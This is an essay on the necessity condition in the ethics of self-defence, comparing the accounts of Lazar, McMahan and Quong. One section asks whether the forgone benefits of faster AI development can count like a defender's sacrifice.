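# How much a defender must sacrifice for a less harmful option, and how the forgone benefits of AI should count

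## What the necessity condition asks and where costs enter

Most people accept that a person may use force to stop an attack. Moral philosophy and law both limit that permission. One limit is the necessity condition, which forbids a defender to inflict or risk harm when a less harmful option is good enough. Ledge, a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), shows why "good enough" is hard to interpret. Villain is culpably attacking Victim, who can save his own life either by pushing Villain off a ledge, which will break Villain's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm.

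A rule of "use the least harmful means" would require Victim to jump, since a broken arm is, by assumption, the smaller injury. Yet it seems permissible for Victim to push. A common repair is to compare the options by morally weighted harm, meaning harm adjusted for who suffers it, and to give harm to Villain less weight because he is to blame for the attack. This helps, but Victim still has no rule to follow until the size of the discount is specified. Suppose the fall would kill Villain. Must Victim then jump and break his arm? Must he jump if he would lose the use of his legs, or if he would have a one in five chance of dying?

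### The conditions on defensive harm

*Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) sets out four conditions for permissible self-defense that philosophers generally accept. The defender must face an unjustified threat. There must be some reason to favor the defender's interests over those of the person he harms. The force must be proportionate to the threat, and it must be necessary to avert it. Lazar observed that philosophers had written a great deal about the other three conditions but had largely neglected necessity.

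The usual reason for favouring the defender is that the attacker is liable. A person is liable when, through his own conduct, he has lost his usual right against a certain amount of defensive harm. If a jealous man is trying to murder a rival, the rival may kill him to survive, and the jealous man has no complaint or claim to compensation. By contrast, when a bystander diverts a runaway trolley towards a workman to save five other people, the workman has done nothing to lose his right against being killed. Diverting the trolley can be justified only if his death is the lesser evil, which requires the good achieved to be substantially greater than the harm done. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. A careful driver who faultlessly loses control of her car, and will kill a pedestrian unless he blows the car up, is liable on some accounts because she chose a risky activity.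 She is not liable on accounts that require blame.

Proportionality requires that the harm done not be excessive for the good achieved. The philosopher Jeff McMahan divides it in two, according to who suffers the harm. Narrow proportionality covers people who are liable to harm, and it limits the harm to the amount they are liable to. A woman about to slap someone over spilled tomato juice is liable to some force, but her victim may not kill her with a flamethrower, even if nothing else would prevent the slap. Wide proportionality covers bystanders, who may be harmed but have done nothing to become liable. If a man under attack throws a grenade that will injure both his attacker and a bystander, it takes a much larger good to justify injuring the bystander than the attacker.

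A defensive act can be proportionate and still be wrong. Joseph and Pummer (2023), in *Rescue and Necessity*, describe a man who is wrongfully trying to kill you. If your only defence is a large grenade that will blow off his arms and legs, using it is proportionate. If you also have a smaller grenade that would stop him equally well but blow off only his left arm, using the large one is still proportionate, because proportionality compares the harm with the threat and your life is still at stake. But you may no longer use it, because it fails the necessity condition, which compares the harm with the other things you could do.

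Less harmful alternatives have to be real options for the defender. Lazar imagines a defender who shoots an attacker dead without knowing that a button hidden under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. The killing was unnecessary given all the facts, but necessary given the evidence a reasonable person in his position would have had. Lazar argues that the ethics of defence should be guided by that evidence. Almost any attacker could in principle be stopped without being killed, for instance by a shot in exactly the right place, so a standard that used all the facts would rule out nearly every lethal defence.

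### What a safer option can cost

The choice between the two grenades is easy because using the small one requires no sacrifice from the defender. Less harmful options usually require some sacrifice, and the kind of sacrifice varies.

A less harmful option may have a lower chance of success. In Lazar's example, a defender can shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving his own life, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. A rule that minimised harm so long as the defence might work would favour disarming her, even if its chance of success fell to 0.1. Such a rule gives almost no weight to the defender's survival. But the case for killing weakens as the gentler method becomes more likely to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that killing for a 0.9 chance of success may become unnecessary once breaking the attacker's arm offers a 0.7 chance.

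The safer option may also leave the defender hurt, as jumping does in Ledge. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan gives a woman two ways to stop a man who is trying to murder her. She can kill him and come away unhurt, or incapacitate him harmlessly and suffer a painful bruise. McMahan thinks she must accept the bruise. If incapacitating him would instead leave her with two broken legs, McMahan is prepared to say that she may kill him, though she may also choose to bear the injury. Her cost threshold, the largest sacrifice that others can require of her to spare this man's life, lies somewhere between the bruise and the broken legs.

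The law may also require a defender to give up some liberty to avoid using deadly force. The Hawaii Revised Statutes provision *Use of force in self-protection* largely follows the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law. It denies a person the right to use deadly force if he knows he can avoid the need for it "with complete safety" by retreating, by giving up a thing to someone who claims a right to it, or by complying with a demand to refrain from something he has no duty to do. He need not retreat from his home or, in most cases, his workplace. The official commentary quotes the Code's drafters, who weighed a life against "the much smaller value that inheres in standing up to an aggression." For force short of deadly, the statute generally requires no retreat. The required sacrifice therefore grows with the harm it would spare, but it is a sacrifice of freedom only, because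 "complete safety" means that a defender need not accept any added danger to his body.

American states differ on how much freedom a defender must give up to avoid violence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands*, thirteen states and the District of Columbia keep a duty to retreat, and seven states keep a duty to comply with demands to refrain from something. The law professor Margaret Raymond objects that duties of this kind let bullies dictate where other people go and what they do. Even the Code does not require a person to hand money to a robber or beg for mercy, although either might avert the violence. These exceptions are hard to derive from the idea of necessity, because in each case a harmless way out exists. They rest instead on lawmakers' judgement that a person should not have to make that sacrifice.

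A less harmful option can also involve lost opportunities. Suppose Valerie is about to save Billy's life when Amanda attacks her. The attack will break Valerie's finger, which will prevent her from rescuing Billy. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the case to argue that Valerie may impose more harm on Amanda than a finger alone would justify, but leaves open how much more. The case bears on necessity in the same way. If Valerie's gentler option is to put up with the broken finger, the losses from that option include Billy's life, and Billy bears most of them rather than Valerie.

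### The traditional rule and what it leaves open

On the traditional understanding, as McMahan states it, a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative would cause less harm and is at least as likely to succeed. This rule gives the right result in the two-grenades case. But it also means that only proportionality, and never necessity, can rule out the most effective defence. Necessity therefore allows Lazar's defender to kill his attacker for a 0.9 chance of survival even if breaking her rib would give him a 0.85 chance, because the rule does not weigh the lesser harm against the slightly lower chance of survival.

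McMahan offers a case in which the traditional rule goes badly wrong. Ten culpable people are about to kill a hundred innocent ones. A rescuer can kill all ten, with a 99 per cent chance of saving the hundred. Or she can kill just one of them, which is certain to save the hundred but will also kill two bystanders. Both options look proportionate. The traditional rule forbids the first because the second is more likely to work and kills fewer people. McMahan thinks, plausibly, that the rescuer must accept the slightly worse odds and spare the bystanders.

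The rule also leaves open how much safety, comfort, freedom or opportunity a defender must give up to use a less harmful option. In Ledge, whether jumping has an "equal chance of success" depends on what counts as success. If success means survival, the two options are equally likely to succeed and the rule can compare the harm they do. If it means escaping unhurt, jumping is less likely to succeed and drops out of the comparison. By the same reasoning, the woman in McMahan's example could kill to avoid a bruise. To settle this, Lazar and McMahan weigh an option's additional harm against the additional protection it brings, while Jonathan Quong starts from a right to rescue that even attackers keep.

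### From defence to AI

There is a similar dispute over artificial intelligence. On 13 September 2026, Gulf News reported in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk wanted development to slow down. President Trump refused. According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he sees leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation, and he and his allies call the safety worries overblown or self-serving.

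A developer or state that continues with riskier AI development typically says it is needed for cures, economic growth or knowledge. The safer option would be to develop AI more slowly or build a narrower range of systems, which would delay some of these gains and perhaps prevent others. These forgone benefits play the same role as Victim's broken arm in Ledge.

The comparison with defence is fairly close for medicine. Disease threatens people's lives, as Villain does, and a cure averts the threat. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, reverse ageing, and help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. Meanwhile, he points out, 170,000 people die every day. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk bypass surgery, and on a model based on that comparison he accepts high probabilities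 of catastrophe. If he is right about what the technology can do, slowing down for safety means that some people will die whom it could have saved.

Necessity would still require comparing the fast path with the slower one, not only with a world that never builds the technology. If careful development would bring the same cure five years later, then only five years of the cure count as a benefit of the fast path. The comparison might also have to include ways of saving different people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this challenge to the usual assumption that necessity compares only ways of saving particular victims from a particular threat. In its example, a defender has time either to save Alice by killing her attacker or to save Vicky by making a loud noise, and it is doubtful that he may kill when he could save a life without killing anyone. By the same reasoning, a state that could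 save as many lives through ordinary medical research would have to count that among its options, even if the research would save different patients.

Rivalry affects which options are available. If China would keep developing AI regardless, an American pause might do little to improve safety, which would make it a poor example of a safer option. A coordinated slowdown, which the heads of the leading laboratories support, is a different option, and its availability depends on what governments can agree on. Garekar reports that such cooperation looks unlikely before a major incident.

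The analogy fails in other respects. Disease involves no unjustified attack, so nobody has lost a right by making one. Some of the promised gains, such as a higher income for someone already comfortable or the answer to an old question in physics, are benefits but avert no threat, and going without them is not like being under attack. Valerie's case shows that lost opportunities can matter in defence, but she stood to lose the chance to save a man's life, and extending the point to economic growth in general would need much more argument.

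The people who would bear the risk have also attacked no one. In Ledge, Victim was allowed to push because Villain's liability made his broken leg count for less. If a passer-by were in Villain's place, the broken leg would count in full, so it would be the worse injury and Victim would have to jump. Nearly everyone whom advanced AI might endanger is in the passer-by's position, so narrow proportionality does not apply to them. A developer who exposes them to the risk of death needs a lesser-evil justification, as the bystander at the trolley switch does, and a modest surplus of benefit over harm is not enough to provide one.

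Unlike the workman on the side-track, many of the people endangered by AI also stand to gain from it, which favours the developer. Bostrom's comparison with surgery relies on this, but a heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes a related objection to comparing AI with a new drug, since a drug's side effects are localised and the risks of AI are global. It also calls for development slow enough to bring the risk of extinction below something like 0.001 per cent per century. Faster development would also benefit some people more than others. A woman of eighty with an incurable illness might need a cure next year, while her healthy grandson could wait for it, but both would face the same risk of catastrophe.

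## The view that harm and cost are traded at the margin

Seth Lazar and Jeff McMahan independently reached much the same answer to how much a defender must give up. They weigh the extra harm an option does to the attacker, compared with a gentler option, against the extra protection it gives the victim. The defender may use the more harmful option only if the extra protection is worth the extra harm. Otherwise he must use the gentler one and accept what he loses by doing so. Lazar gives the fuller statement in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, where he starts from the everyday meaning of "necessary" and revises his definition whenever a case shows it is wrong.

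### From least harm to marginal comparison

In ordinary English, a harm is necessary to avert a threat if there is no other way to avert it. Harm comes in degrees, so Lazar first defines a harm as necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. A man who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg.

That definition counts only harm to the attacker. Suppose the defender can stop her by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Either wound would harm her equally, but a shot at the leg might also hit a bystander, so he should aim at the arm. Proportionality alone does not explain why. As Lazar points out, if the defender were saving nine other people as well as himself, some harm to the bystander could well be proportionate. Shooting at the leg would still be wrong, because he could save the same ten people without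 it. Harm to everyone must therefore count, though not equally. If the arm wound were worse than the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined, a rule of least total harm would require him to endanger the bystander to spare the attacker. Lazar therefore replaces harm with morally weighted harm.

The next revision accounts for what the defender knows. The hidden button was a harmless option that he had no way of discovering, and Lazar adds a case of the opposite kind. A defender could shoot his attacker in the head without endangering the bystander beside her, but he throws a grenade instead. By luck, the attacker's body blocks the blast, she survives and the bystander is unhurt. The grenade did less harm than the shot would have done, but throwing it was reckless given his evidence. Defining necessity in terms of risk handles this case, since throwing a grenade generally risks more harm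 than firing a rifle. It does not handle the button, because pressing it would have risked less harm than shooting. The definition therefore needs to include both risk and the defender's evidence. A harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with that evidence could not avert the threat by risking less morally weighted harm.

All these definitions assume that an option either can or cannot avert the threat. They therefore require the defender to disarm his attacker with a 0.5 chance of success rather than shoot her with a 0.9 chance. Lazar first tries comparing options only by harm once their chance of success reaches a threshold, but any particular figure would be arbitrary. He then uses proportionality to set the threshold. The defender may seek the best chance of survival available without disproportionate harm, but must use the least harmful way of getting a chance that good.

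This is in effect the traditional rule. It fails when disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of working, because it gives the attacker's interests no weight against even the slightest gain in safety. It also fails when the attacker will use a bystander as a shield if the defender shoots, because it still permits shooting, if proportionate, whenever shooting is even slightly more likely to work than disarming.

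Relaxing "an equal or better chance" to "a similar or better chance" is not enough, Lazar argues, because wherever the boundary of "similar" falls, the same kind of counterexample arises just beyond it. Article 57(3) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is a rule of this relaxed kind. It requires forces choosing between objectives of similar military advantage to attack the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar imagines a commander who must kill twenty elite soldiers hiding in a block of flats with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably succeed but kill many of the civilians. Snipers would endanger none of them, but a few soldiers would escape, enough that the two options are not "similar". Lazar thinks the commander should use the snipers, but the article permits the artillery if it is proportionate, no matter how many civilians the snipers would spare.

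Lazar concludes that no threshold will work and that the defender has to weigh harm and protection directly. In his final formula, a defensive harm is necessary if a reasonable agent with the defender's evidence would find no less harmful option that makes the extra harm unjustified. The extra harm is the additional risk of morally weighted harm compared with that option, and only a matching reduction in the risk to the people under threat can justify it. That risk includes injuries the defender would suffer. Suppose a defender could stop his attacker by shooting and killing her, or just as effectively by disarming her, which would break her rib and his arm. He has to ask whether avoiding a broken arm justifies killing her rather than breaking her rib.

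### Which options pass the test

Lazar illustrates the formula with pairs of numbers, in which the first is the morally weighted harm an option inflicts and the second is the harm it averts. If the options are [10, 10] and [11, 10], the second option is unnecessary even on the simplest view, because it inflicts one more unit of harm and averts no more. If the options are [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units and averts four more. One unit is again superfluous, so the formula excludes this option even though it offers more protection.

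The example is not ideal because [15, 14] inflicts more weighted harm than it averts, so it is disproportionate anyway. If both options averted ten more units, they would become [10, 20] and [15, 24]. Both would be proportionate, and the second would still inflict five more units of harm than the first to avert four more. The traditional rule would allow the second option as the most effective proportionate defence, but Lazar's formula would not.

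Now suppose the more harmful option is [15, 26]. It passes because it averts six more units than [10, 20] for five more units of harm. But [10, 20] also passes, because the formula tests each option only against those that do less harm, and [10, 20] compares well with doing nothing. A defender who is reluctant to hurt his attacker may therefore choose [10, 20] and accept less protection.

Lazar gives a case in which a man can shoot his attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting is the most likely to save him, while beheading and disarming are less likely to work, and equally so. Lazar assumes that the better odds of shooting justify the additional harm, so shooting and disarming both satisfy the formula. Beheading doesn't, because disarming works just as well and leaves her alive. If disarming were impossible, beheading would satisfy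 the formula too, even though shooting is more likely to save him, because both kill her and the formula doesn't require a defender to choose the best odds for himself.

Which options are available also depends on who is choosing. Lazar imagines three people, each attacked by a different person. Each defender can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Each killing passes the test when judged separately, because no defender can carry out the joint plan alone, but the three killings fail it when judged as the group's choice. Lazar argues that people who act together must meet the test as a group, and that this can give them a duty to coordinate.

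A defender can usually do nothing, and comparing an option with doing nothing amounts to testing whether the option is proportionate. Lazar infers that a necessary harm is always proportionate so long as the defender has at least one proportionate option. He adds this proviso because sometimes no option is proportionate. Suppose an attacker is about to break a man's wrist while he is standing on a pressure pad. If he stays there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts his foot, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot is necessary because it is the less harmful option, but a year in hospital is too much harm to inflict to save a wrist. Lazar thinks the man should lift his foot as the lesser wrong, without claiming to be justified in self-defence.

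### McMahan's conversion method

On McMahan's "trade-off interpretation", the necessary option is the one with the morally best balance between harm prevented and harm caused. Prevention can vary in both probability and amount, so a defence might have a 99 per cent chance of averting all of the harm or be certain to avert 99 per cent of it. McMahan argues for the interpretation mainly with cases in which the most reliable defence would kill bystanders, such as one with ten attackers and a hundred victims.

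He admits that there is no simple account of what makes one trade-off better than another, but he offers a method that turns the question about necessity into one about proportionality. He first sets aside the option of submitting to the attack, since nobody requires that of the victim. He then treats the less harmful defence as the default, meaning what will happen unless she chooses a more harmful one. Finally, he asks whether the greater harm would be proportionate if its only purpose were to avoid the sacrifice the default involves.

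McMahan applies the method to a case he calls Kill or Allow Bruising, in which a woman can avoid a painful bruise only by killing her would-be murderer. Incapacitating him is clearly permissible and would save her life, so killing him would only spare her the bruise. Killing someone to avoid a bruise is disproportionate even if he is attempting murder, so she must accept the bruise. If incapacitating him would leave him able to break both her legs, the question is whether killing him to save her legs would be proportionate, given that he is trying to murder her. If it would, no option is morally better than killing him, and killing him is necessary.

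She could also let him break her legs. McMahan agrees with Lazar that a necessary option need not be the only permissible one. But he suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her would not have this choice if neither option were worse for the rescuer than the other. That seems right, because the victim would suffer the injury if the rescuer chose mercy. If so, only the person who will bear the greater sacrifice may choose to accept it.

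The method is useful because people have firmer views about killing to prevent a bruise than about what makes a trade-off good. One difficulty is that the man in the converted question is still a would-be murderer, even though the harm at stake is now only a pair of broken legs. This matters only if an attacker's blame increases the amount of force that is proportionate, as several philosophers think it does. If they are right, a woman might be allowed to kill a would-be murderer to save her legs, but not a man who only ever meant to break them.

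Jonathan Quong disagrees. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, two men, Frank and Gary, each threaten the same wrongful assault. Frank is mildly drunk because his friends secretly gave him alcohol, and Gary is sober. Quong finds it implausible that some amount of force would be proportionate against Gary but not against Frank. If he is right, murderous intent alone cannot determine whether the woman may kill to save her legs.

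### The missing exchange rate

Neither account specifies how much weight an attacker's injuries should get relative to a defender's. Lazar acknowledges that everything depends on these weights and that unscrupulous people could choose them to suit themselves. He answers that philosophers should argue openly for particular weights. He thinks a fixed rule would not avoid the problem, because it would just impose one view of how much each side's interests matter.

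A few judgements about cases narrow the range considerably. Let the defender's life count as 1, and let *d* be the weight of his attacker's death after the discount. Assume that shooting is certain to kill her, that a risk counts in proportion to its probability, and that her broken rib is small enough to ignore. If disarming her offers a chance *p* of survival and shooting offers 0.9, shooting passes only when *d* is no greater than 0.9 − *p*. So if the defender may shoot when disarming offers 0.5, *d* is at most 0.4. If, as Lazar holds, he may not shoot when disarming offers 0.85, *d* is more than 0.05. The Stanford Encyclopedia's tentative judgement that killing may become unnecessary at 0.7 would raise the lower limit to about 0.2.

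These limits help answer the questions that Ledge left open. If the fall would kill Villain, Victim must jump and break his own arm, because a broken arm is not nearly as bad as a one in twenty chance of death. For the same reason, Lazar's defender may not kill to avoid a broken arm. If Victim would lose the use of his legs by jumping, he may well be allowed to push, since many people would run a considerable risk of death to avoid that. If jumping carried a one in five chance of death, he would still have to jump under the Encyclopedia's figure. That is a lot to ask for the sake of someone trying to murder him, which is some reason to doubt the figure.

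The same arithmetic reveals a conflict between Lazar and McMahan. If the woman may kill her attacker to avoid two broken legs, then *d* can be no greater than the badness of two broken legs. Lazar's judgement about the 0.85 case puts *d* above 0.05, so two broken legs must be worse than a one in twenty chance of death. Yet most people would surely choose the broken legs. The discount might differ between the cases, since McMahan's attacker is highly culpable and Lazar does not specify how much his is to blame. If it does not differ, one of the two judgements must be given up. So even without a fixed rate, accepting a verdict about one case limits what defenders of the view can accept about others. The same kind of comparison could apply to a year's delay of AI, given estimates of the risk avoided and the benefits lost.

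### Comparing several options

When a defender has more than two options, McMahan suggests taking the least harmful one as the default and comparing the others with it one at a time. The defender rules out any option that would be disproportionate as an alternative to the default. If an option is morally better than the default, it becomes the default for the remaining comparisons. The defender ends up with the best option, or several equally good ones.

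McMahan raises a serious objection to this procedure, which he credits to the philosopher Larry Temkin. The procedure assumes that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But some factor may matter when comparing A with C that doesn't matter when comparing A with B or B with C, and then C could be better than A.

Suppose three people attack a man together, and he can end the attack by injuring any one of them. The injury would do 10 units of harm to Ann, 12 to Ben or 14 to Cal. Ben is slightly more to blame than Ann, and Cal slightly more than Ben. If slight differences in blame don't matter, it is better to injure Ann than Ben, and better to injure Ben than Cal. But Cal is much more to blame than Ann, so it may be better to injure Cal than Ann. McMahan's procedure then gives different results depending on the order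 of the comparisons. If Ann is the default, a defender who considers Ben and then Cal will injure Cal, but one who considers Cal and then Ben will injure Ben.

McMahan replies that the problem may affect every method of ranking defensive options, though he accepts that a method without it would probably be better. A better reply is that slight differences in blame always count a little. Each option can then have a fixed score, as in Lazar's table, and fixed scores cannot produce a cycle. McMahan could also appeal to his own view of liability, on which a slight difference in responsibility can decide who should bear an unavoidable harm. That view would favour injuring Cal throughout, but it would mean doing 14 units of harm when 10 would have been enough.

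Such cases matter because combatants in war often have to decide how to distribute harm among several attackers, as Tomlin (2020) points out in *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*. He begins with two equally responsible attackers. Injuring either would end both attacks, but one injury would be 10 units of harm and the other 20. Most people would say that the defender must choose the smaller injury, but they can reach that answer only by comparing harms to two different people. Tomlin also argues that the defender should consider the "narrow proportionality shortfall", the gap between the most harm an attacker is liable to and the harm he actually suffers.

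Underwood (2019), in the Oxford thesis *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, uses this idea to argue that Lazar's formula leaves too much out. One hooligan is about to paralyse a victim, and another is about to break the victim's ankles. A defender can stop both attacks by breaking either the first hooligan's legs or the second one's ankles. Breaking the ankles would do less harm, but Underwood thinks it is better to break the legs, because the first hooligan would still suffer much less than he is liable to. Underwood regards the discount as roughly equal for both men, since both are culpable, so it cannot explain why breaking the legs is better.

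Underwood's formula compares all the "marginal moral costs" of the options, including whether the defender intends a harm or merely foresees it. A supporter of Lazar could instead apply a larger discount to harm suffered by the man who threatens the worse injury, and reach the same verdict with only two quantities. Underwood's formula fits more cases but gives a defender less guidance, because it sets no limit on what he should weigh.

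### Where the discount comes from

The view also needs a reason to discount an attacker's interests. Lazar leaves open whether that reason is the attacker's liability or the defender's "prerogative", a permission to give his own interests more weight than other people's.

How much a defender must sacrifice depends partly on what makes someone liable to defensive harm. In a case of Robert Nozick's, the wind blows a woman down a well, where she will crush a trapped man unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. She would otherwise survive the fall. Suppose he could also save himself by squeezing into a gap in the wall, but would lose a hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that base liability on blame or responsibility imply that she is not liable. Her death then counts in full, and he must sacrifice the hand. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that the woman is liable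 because she will violate his right not to be killed, even though she is not acting. If her liability means that her death is heavily discounted, he may be permitted to kill her to save his hand.

A prerogative could also favour the man, but a stranger could not necessarily act on it for him, and the woman would have her own prerogative to fight back. It is also hard to explain why a prerogative would not let people kill bystanders who were in their way.

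McMahan's view also risks circularity, because he has argued that attackers are not liable to unnecessary harm. If liability explains the discount, and the discount determines what is necessary, then what is necessary cannot also determine liability. He can avoid this by separating the grounds of liability from its extent, a distinction Underwood takes from Lazar. The attacker's responsibility for the threat explains why his interests count for less, and comparing the options then determines how much harm he is liable to. Joseph and Pummer give a reason to limit the discount further. They think attackers lose their rights only against harm that averts threats they intend or are responsible for. If a woman breaks her attacker's arm to escape an unrelated runaway trolley, his injury should count in full.

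Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, distinguishes whether a defender's act is justified from whether it wrongs the attacker. He argues that innocent aggressors lose only their right against necessary defence, while culpable aggressors also lose certain rights against unnecessary defence, on grounds of reciprocity. If a would-be murderer has lost his right against being killed to spare the defender a bruise, killing him for that reason would not wrong him, even though it fails McMahan's test.

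The size of the discount also depends on how sure the defender is that he faces an unjustified attack from someone who is liable. Lazar argues that as this confidence falls, harm to the target counts for more and protection for the defender counts for less. A person facing an unprovoked attempt on her life can usually be confident of both points. Soldiers often cannot, because they may not know whether their side's cause is just or how far a particular enemy is responsible for the threat. They would then have to accept more risk to spare the enemy, and in an extreme case might have to surrender. Lazar thinks this would rule out too much killing in war, and argues for a more permissive standard there. Quong's alternative account is based on the attacker's right to be rescued and does not depend on a discount.

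## The view that attackers are owed a limited sacrifice

Jonathan Quong holds that everyone has a right to be rescued from serious harm when someone else can do it with a moderate sacrifice, and that even a man attempting murder keeps this right. On his view, a woman who kills her attacker when she could easily have escaped violates that right. She must give up as much to spare him as she would be required to give up to pull him out of a river. Quong first developed the idea with Joanna Firth in a 2012 article and revised it in his book *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020).

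### Why an attacker keeps the right

Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs the attacker. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff. The victim has a gun, but he could also parachute to safety at little risk. McMahan holds that people are liable only to necessary harm, so the gunman is not liable to be shot. That explains why shooting him would wrong him, but it also suggests that he may shoot back in self-defence. Other philosophers hold that the gunman's liability depends only on his own conduct. They can deny that he may shoot back, but they have to say that his victim does him no wrong by killing him needlessly. This is especially hard to believe when the attacker is blameless, like a homeowner who mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer. If the visitor could save himself by stepping aside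 but kills her instead, he seems to wrong her.

Firth and Quong propose that attackers start with two rights and forfeit only one by attacking. They lose their "agency right", the ordinary right against proportionate defensive harm. They keep a "humanitarian right" to urgently needed resources, or to protection from serious harm, when others can provide them at a reasonably small sacrifice. The gunman is therefore only partially liable, and shooting him violates the right he still has. Steinhoff notes that because this right covers only serious harm, attackers can still be liable to minor unnecessary harm. On this view, for example, a defender who shoves her attacker when she could have sidestepped him does not wrong him.

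Quong argues that nobody can forfeit the humanitarian right, because respecting it demands little of other people and its holder stands to gain a great deal. The claim is plausible in easy cases. If a prison catches fire, the guards must let out the murderers too. If a woman has shot her attacker in the chest and he is lying helpless, she must call an ambulance, even though he needs one only because he tried to kill her. These cases are good evidence that wrongdoing does not cancel the right to be rescued, but weaker evidence about what a defender owes during an attack, because the prisoners and the wounded man are no longer threatening anyone.

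In his book, Quong bases the whole necessity condition on the duty of rescue that everyone, including the defender, owes to the attacker. On his view, a defensive harm is necessary if inflicting it is consistent with that duty. He applies this to a case called Two Options, in which Albert has begun a life-threatening attack on Betty at a party, and she can either kill him or go home. Killing him would be proportionate, and he would have no complaint if she had no other way to survive. But if she goes home, she saves his life and loses only the rest of her evening, so she must go.

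### How large a sacrifice rescue requires

Quong sets the threshold at the "moderate" sacrifice that rescuers in general must make. This is imprecise, but most people have some sense of what they owe a stranger in danger, and they can apply it to Lazar's and McMahan's cases. Nobody has to break his own arm to save a stranger from a broken leg, so Victim may push in Ledge. Anyone should accept a painful bruise to save a life, so the woman in McMahan's case may not kill her attacker to avoid one. Few people think that a passer-by must suffer two broken legs to save a stranger, so she may kill to avoid that injury.

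The rescue account seems to conflict with Lazar's view of risk. Lazar thinks that a defender may not kill just to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9. By choosing the less harmful method, the defender would accept an extra one in twenty chance of death to save another person's life. Most people would admire a passer-by who ran that risk for a drowning stranger, but would not think he had to. If he does not have to, then on the rescue account Lazar's defender may kill. Rejecting Lazar's verdict would also resolve its conflict with McMahan's verdict about the broken legs.

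Other cases remain hard. If the fall in Ledge would kill Villain, Victim must jump only if people have to accept a broken arm to save a life, and people disagree about that. The rescue account replaces the question of how heavily to discount an attacker's death with the more familiar question of what rescuers owe.

One objection to using rescue as the standard is that people usually have to sacrifice much more to avoid killing someone than to save someone. A driver must crash her car, and perhaps injure herself badly, rather than run over a pedestrian, but she would not have to injure herself as badly to save a pedestrian from someone else's car. The necessity condition limits harming, so it should require a defender to sacrifice more than a duty of rescue would.

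Quong replies with two cases. In Attack, Betty can kill Albert without sacrificing anything, or she can jump to safety by making some sacrifice *C*. In Drowning, Albert falls into a lake while attacking her. She can pull him out by making the same sacrifice, and he will then be unable to resume the attack. Quong thinks the most Betty must sacrifice is the same in both cases, even though she would kill Albert in one and merely let him die in the other. Joseph and Pummer change Drowning to make the comparison closer. In their version, if Betty does nothing, Albert will step onto a faulty bridge and drown, which will end the attack. If she jumps into an alcove, at sacrifice *C*, he will turn back before he reaches the bridge.

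Joseph and Pummer agree with Quong about this pair, because Albert has forfeited the right that normally makes killing worse than letting die. He keeps only a claim to rescue, which is equally strong whether the danger comes from Betty's gun or from the lake.

### Is sparing an attacker a way of rescuing him?

The philosopher Cécile Fabre accepts much of Quong's theory of defence but not his account of necessity. She agrees that Betty must pull Albert out of the lake and call an ambulance for him. But in Two Options, Betty would be killing him, and it is odd to describe that as failing to rescue him. Fabre thinks Betty would be breaching a duty not to harm.

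Quong anticipated this objection and argued that a duty of rescue can sometimes explain a duty not to harm. Suppose you hire me as a bodyguard, and I agree to protect you even if I must sacrifice a great deal. A runaway trolley is about to hit me, and I could divert it towards you. Quong thinks I might have been allowed to divert it if we had no contract, though this is controversial. I may not divert it because of the contract, and he takes this to show that my duty to protect you is the basis of my duty not to divert the trolley.

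Fabre replies that the bodyguard's contract creates two separate duties, a stricter duty to protect you and a stricter duty not to harm you. She compares the bodyguard to a parent. Someone who decides to raise a child takes on a stronger duty to protect the child from others, and also does a greater wrong if she hits the child herself. Both duties come from her decision to raise the child, so it would be strange to derive the duty not to hit from the duty to protect. This account seems more natural for the bodyguard too.

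She also finds the rescue account incoherent. The account holds that Albert has forfeited his right not to be killed by Betty. But if Betty can rescue him only by not killing him, his right to be rescued amounts to a right not to be killed, so he seems both to have that right and to lack it.

This second charge is less persuasive. A tenant who stops paying rent may lose his right to stay in a flat, but if there is a blizzard outside, the landlord may still have to let him stay the night. The tenant has lost one claim to be there but kept a weaker one. Albert could likewise lose his ordinary claim not to be killed but keep a claim that holds only when sparing him requires little sacrifice.

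Quong could also stop describing the claim as one to rescue. In 2012, he and Firth treated the humanitarian right as including both a right to be rescued and a right not to suffer harms that others could easily avoid inflicting. That would answer Fabre's objection to the word "rescue", but she points out that it assumes what Quong needs to prove, which is that attackers keep their right against avoidable harm. The prison fire and ambulance cases do not establish this, because in both the wrongdoer needs active help.

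### Does an attacker's fault reduce what he can ask?

Fabre's other main objection concerns the size of the sacrifice. She imagines that Albert ignores Betty's warnings and goes swimming in a stormy sea. Betty can save him gently, by making a sacrifice she would have to make if there were no other way. Or she can hurt him slightly more and sacrifice slightly less. Fabre thinks Betty may choose the rougher rescue because Albert's recklessness put him in danger. If recklessness can shift some of the burden to him, attempted murder should too. So a defender who has to kill her attacker may sometimes choose a slightly more painful method to spare herself some sacrifice, even if she would have had to make that sacrifice to save him from drowning.

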